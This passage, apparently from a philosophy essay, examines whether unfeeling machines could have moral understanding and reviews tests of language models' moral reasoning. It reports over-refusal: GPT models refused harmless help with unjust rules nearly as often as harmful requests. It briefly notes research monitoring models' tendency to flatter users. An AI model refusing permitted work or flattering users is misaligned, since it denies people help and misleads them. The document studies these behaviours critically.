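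A robot could do all this by following a rulebook, so Semler requires moral understanding as well. She finds that none of the abilities on Hills's list involves feeling. Sliwa gives experience a larger role, but only as one of several routes to understanding. The robot could use the other routes, though its understanding might be less rich.

This account is hardest to defend when an explanation depends on what a feeling is like. The robot can explain that withholding morphine from a patient would be wrong because he would be in pain, and pain is bad for whoever has it. If someone asks why pain is bad, the natural answer is that it feels awful, and the robot has to take people's word for that. The trainee coordinator also relied on someone else's word, but unlike her, the robot could tell when the reason no longer applied, for example by working out that a fully anaesthetised patient is not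 suffering. The robot's ignorance of what pain feels like might never affect its decisions, but some philosophers would still consider it a failure to understand.

### Searle's room and Véliz's zombies

John Searle's objection to thinking computers is about meaning more than feeling. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes and passes back the ones the rules prescribe, and his answers convince Chinese speakers that someone inside understands Chinese. He does everything that a computer running the program would do and still understands none of it, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. If the questions were about two kidney patients, the man could give the name of the one who should live without knowing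 that anybody was ill.

A common reply is that the man is one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand a word. Defenders of the reply think his head would then contain a second system that did understand. Describing the room in more detail would not settle the dispute, because the two sides could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether the system understands Chinese.

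If Semler's robot is only running a program, Searle would deny that it means anything by "pain", however skilfully it uses the word. But his argument does not show that no machine could understand. Searle thought that a machine could obviously think because, in a line *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes, "We are precisely such machines." A machine that had whatever gives brains their understanding could understand too. So his argument supports the incapacity premise only for systems that have nothing beyond a program.

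In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) observes that people have largely stopped worrying about whether digital assistants really understand, so long as the assistants do what they are told. She thinks this attitude is fine for intelligence but not for morality. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but with no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, just as people do, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks existing algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither could be a moral agent.

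In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She argues that an AI that feels nothing cannot value anything. What people call its values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each.

That describes the scores in the kidney-exchange algorithm well. It fits a full zombie less clearly, because a zombie could argue about whether the items belonged on the list. Semler imagines a zombie that harms someone, then explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should stop people from holding it responsible.

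Véliz has a practical reason for refusing. Like the critics of agency laundering, she worries that people will use machines to escape blame, and she adds that punishing something that cannot suffer or value its freedom would be only for show. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but it does not bear on whether the system understood what it did. A hospital could be responsible for using a system even if the system understood patients well.

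Véliz also wrote in 2021 that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. Language models have made this less clear. In his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes asking Anthropic's Claude to help him find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust or absurd rules. Claude was reluctant and explained why, but was reassured when he addressed its concerns. Véliz could say that Lazar's reply was just more input, but a reason one person gives another is also input, so the difference would have to be that the person cares about the reason.

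Her argument about goals is stronger. She writes that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after thinking about what it has done. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks treats a similar ability as the core of moral judgement. Whatever someone wants to do, they can still ask whether it would be good. The critics of the liver score asked whether life-years were the right thing to maximise, and a system that had to maximise life-years could not ask that. Sparks sees no reason to think that building a machine with this ability is impossible, though nobody yet knows how.

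### Never having felt pain or feared death

Véliz thinks people need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like to understand someone else's pain, but they need not have suffered the same pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. When people consider hurting someone, they remember being hurt themselves, and the memory makes them hesitate.

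Semler doubts that such memories are what allow people to understand other lives. Suppose Mel has often been sad but has never been depressed. If she told a depressed friend that she understood because of her own sadness, the friend could reasonably object. Mel would do better to listen to her friend. People can also see why it matters that somebody is a refugee without having been one, and why it is wrong to harm an octopus without any idea of what being an octopus is like. In each case, their own experience helps them only a little.

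But Mel has felt something, and so has everyone else in these examples. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents must explain why a small amount of experience, and nothing else, makes understanding possible. That is a fair demand if they say that no machine could ever understand. But a hospital that thinks understanding matters should want evidence that the particular machine it might rely on does understand, and the possibility of Semler's robot doesn't provide it.

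The view that only those who have suffered can understand suffering also applies to people. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them became a surgeon, she would have to learn from her patients how much an incision hurt and how much morphine they needed. She would not know what their pain felt like, but it would be odd to say that she did not understand why they wanted the morphine. Véliz could agree, because the surgeon has presumably been lonely or disappointed and so knows what it is like for something to feel bad.

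A doctor who feels very little is a harder case. Suppose one doctor cries when a patient dies. Another feels almost nothing, but remembers that the patient had hoped to see his daughter graduate, and tells her so. The second doctor seems to understand the death at least as well as the first. He may be drawing on what he used to feel, if he became numb after twenty years on the ward. But if he has never felt much for anyone, people may wonder whether he understands or has only learned what to say.

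Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral understanding. They can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy, and she thinks this leaves them unable to appreciate morality. Semler suggests that they may understand it and not care, or that wider problems with governing themselves are to blame. Psychopaths also feel pain and pleasure, which complicates Véliz's argument. If they lack moral understanding, having felt pain is not enough for it, and if they have it, sympathy is not necessary. Either result suggests that a memory of pain is not what separates good judges from bad ones, though neither shows that a being that had never felt anything could understand morality.

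Experience seems even less important for understanding why death is bad, since nobody alive has experienced being dead. Fear of death is not essential either, since an old woman who is ready to die may still see why it would be terrible for the 28-year-old liver patient. On a common view, death is bad because it prevents good things in life. Some of those are pleasures, but others are not feelings, such as finishing a book or bringing up a child. A robot that had aims of its own, as Semler thinks it could, would know what it is for an aim to fail, even if it felt nothing. The argument from experience is therefore stronger for pain than for the loss of a life, although the robot would still not know what a pleasant morning was like for the older kidney patient.

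People also make mistakes when they judge a life unlike theirs by their own experience. The public may give low scores to life with a disability because people imagine how they would feel if they suddenly had to live that way. A machine with no feelings to project would have to rely on what disabled people say about their lives, which would be an advantage in this case. But if nobody had asked disabled people, the machine would have no way to correct the mistake.

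Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who thinks that oppressed people usually know more about oppression because they encounter it more often and have more reason to study it, though others can learn about it too. For Dror, it matters more that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, than exactly what it felt like. Similarly, a transplant service needs to know how much a patient suffers when liver disease causes constant itching. It could ask patients how much of their remaining life they would give up to be free of the itching. Someone who has itched for a year might guess the answer sooner, but would still have to ask whether other patients felt the same.

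### Having a life of one's own

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) tells the story of Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. A friend reminds him of an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

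Most readers will think something has gone wrong when Adam relies on an app for his decision about his father, although nothing is wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage interest or taking a garage's advice about a noisy car. Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation for Adam, but nobody else can make his decision about his father. If he later regrets it, he will be regretting something he did himself, and the app's good record will not help him.

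Adam could still take advice, but it matters who gives it. A woman who once had to decide whether her own mother should stay on life support may help him see what is at stake, because her life gives weight to her words. The same words printed on a tea towel may be banal. Sparrow calls this weight moral authority, and argues that machines cannot have it because they do not have lives that could show whether they understood. He can hardly imagine a machine whose life was "blighted by guilt". He adds that people see remorse in one another's faces and bodies, but no amount of output from a machine could show that its remorse was real.

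This explains what is wrong with Adam's night's sleep, but Adam is deciding about his father, while a transplant service must not treat any patient as its own. A coordinator who put her father at the top of the list because the decision was personal to her would lose her job. Moral authority in Sparrow's sense makes a person worth listening to, which is also different from legitimacy. The minister on the Seattle committee probably had plenty of moral authority, but he still doubted that he had the right to choose.

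Sparrow can reply that public rules also pose moral problems for particular people, namely those who write and use them. He concludes that machines do no ethics at all, so a system's designers and users have to do all of it and answer for what the system does. This view allows something like the liver score, if its makers take responsibility for the choices in it. A system that must handle situations nobody can foresee is harder to justify, and he thinks that high enough stakes may be a strong reason not to use one.

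A young doctor who has never lost anyone has little authority of this kind, at least about grief. She might give Adam poor advice about his father but still allocate a bed well. To rule out a machine but not her, Sparrow would have to say that being able to have such a life and to feel remorse is enough. That is reasonable, but it makes the requirement more about who can bear responsibility than about who understands the patients.

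Semler also allows for requirements of this kind. She says that even if robots could be moral agents without consciousness, some decisions should perhaps be left to conscious agents. Someone who opposes robot judges on this ground would have to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing, and the same would apply to allocating organs.

### Tests of what models notice

The robot's capacities are assumed for the thought experiment, and Semler does not claim that any existing system has them. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that existing AI systems lack mental states and moral understanding. It also argues that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because what should be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. That argument depends partly on what the systems can do, which has changed since the thesis was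 finished in January 2025.

Acceptable answers are not enough to show this understanding, because a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Haas et al., 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tests for more than acceptable answers by dividing moral competence into five parts. The study asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to read short descriptions of moral problems and say which features mattered, how much, why, what to conclude, and what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each part.

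The first twelve cases came from published research, and most of their details were relevant. No model did significantly worse than people on any part, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered, and the first two were also worse at judging how much it mattered. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

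The differences were modest, though the researchers call the reversal striking. Claude had the largest deficit, and its score implies that judges would have preferred its list of relevant features to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The human answers were also better than typical, because the researchers chose the best of four to six people's answers to each of the first cases and selected answers in the same way for the new ones. That makes the models' early success more impressive and their later failure less serious. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases, so either training in philosophy doesn't help with such problems or the judges could not tell that it had helped.

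Allocation involves this kind of buried fact. A patient's file might mention, on the ninth page, that he missed three appointments because his clinic had moved to a town with no bus service. A reader who overlooked that reason might treat him as unreliable, and arguing skillfully from the missed appointments would not correct the mistake.

Lazar, who also worked on that study, reports that newer models have largely overcome this weakness. His team generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant detail, a surrounding conversation or deliberate distractions. The lists stayed much the same, except those from a very small model, which changed greatly. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy. It also compares a model's answers only with its own earlier answers, so a model that missed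 the same relevant feature both times would still look consistent.

MoReBench tests models on moral problems, using detailed marking guides written by philosophers. The best models had scored about 60 to 70 per cent, but nobody knew how people would score, so it was unclear whether this was poor. When Lazar's team marked answers against guides written by models, scores rose as high as 89 per cent. Models may find these guides easier to satisfy because they share the blind spots of the models that wrote them. But scores also improved significantly when the team removed ambiguities from the philosophers' guides, which suggests that unclear marking had hidden some of the models' ability.

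Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". But whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already decided what is worth mentioning. The housewife on the Seattle committee had the same difficulty with written cases, and wished she could meet the candidates. Lazar's team has begun to test models on video, with 190 labelled clips, but has no human results for comparison.

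### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Lazar distinguishes being able to recognise and understand reasons from being disposed to act on them. A person may know exactly what she should do and not do it, like Dishaw's hedge fund manager, or do the right thing without being able to say why. Most of the tests so far concern recognising reasons. Lazar suspects that nothing fundamental prevents models from acting on reasons too, but says much work remains. OpenAI, among others, has funded his research, though several of his results show its models performing poorly.

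For one of those results, his team asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody. The team also included cases where refusal was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while xAI's Grok helped with many requests of both kinds. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better. Suppose a rule requires patients to confirm in person each month that they still want a transplant, but one patient is too ill to leave another hospital. Someone who understood why the rule existed would see that a phone call would be enough. A model that refused to help the patient arrange one would not be acting on the rule's purpose, even if it could state that purpose.

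The team also tested whether a model's choices are consistent, building on the work by Mazeika and colleagues that produced the exchange rates between lives. It wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing increasing amounts of something good or bad. One series might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The team then had the models choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. If a model picks saving ten people over the alternative in 60 per cent of trials, it should pick saving a hundred at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test, while a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant scored 10 per cent.

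A model can encode the principle that saving more people is better and still make choices that don't reflect it. Lazar warns that these forced choices do not predict what models would do in real situations. But if a hospital asked a model only which patient should get a kidney, the model's answer would be its action, and the hospital would have to compare many answers to find out whether the model's stated reasons had guided them.

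Some writers think that acting on reasons also requires caring about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without feeling. Semler answers that a robot could want other people to be well off without feeling anything, and might even be less selfish than people, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. It is hard to tell from a language model's answers whether it has even this kind of desire, because a system that cared about patients could give the same answers as one that imitated caring.

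### Looking inside the models

Some researchers look for evidence inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which each layer of the network changes before the model picks its next word. Researchers can record these numbers while the model reads frightening passages and again while it reads calm ones. The average difference between the two sets of recordings may correspond to fear. Researchers can then add this difference to the numbers and see whether the model's answers change.

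Lazar cites two studies of this general kind. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) used such differences to monitor and control character traits, including a tendency to flatter users. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotions that influenced what a model did, but cautioned that this did not show that the model felt anything.

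Work like this could help with the facsimile problem. Suppose researchers found a pattern in the model that appeared whenever somebody stood to lose years of life, whether in a hospital file, a story about a shipwreck or a letter in another language that never mentioned death. That would be evidence that the model was not just matching phrases. If suppressing the pattern made the model stop giving weight to a patient's remaining years, that would be evidence that the pattern helped to produce its decisions, and better evidence than the model's written reasons.

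However, researchers may mislabel a pattern. One they call "loss of life" might instead track a gloomy tone, so they would have to test it on cheerful descriptions of fatal diseases and gloomy descriptions of lost umbrellas. Suppressing the pattern might also disturb other things the model does, which would make the change in its decisions hard to interpret.

Even a correct name would not settle the dispute about experience. Lazar asks whether finding something that works like an emotion behind a model's moral judgements would support sentimentalism, the theory that such judgements depend on emotions. It might, but it could also support Semler by showing that something can function like an emotion without anyone feeling it. Similarly, a scan of the Seattle surgeon's brain would not have shown what his dreadful doubt felt like. People could believe he felt it because he told them and they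 were made much like him. A language model's report of doubt is weaker evidence because the model learned to describe doubt from the writing of people who had felt it.
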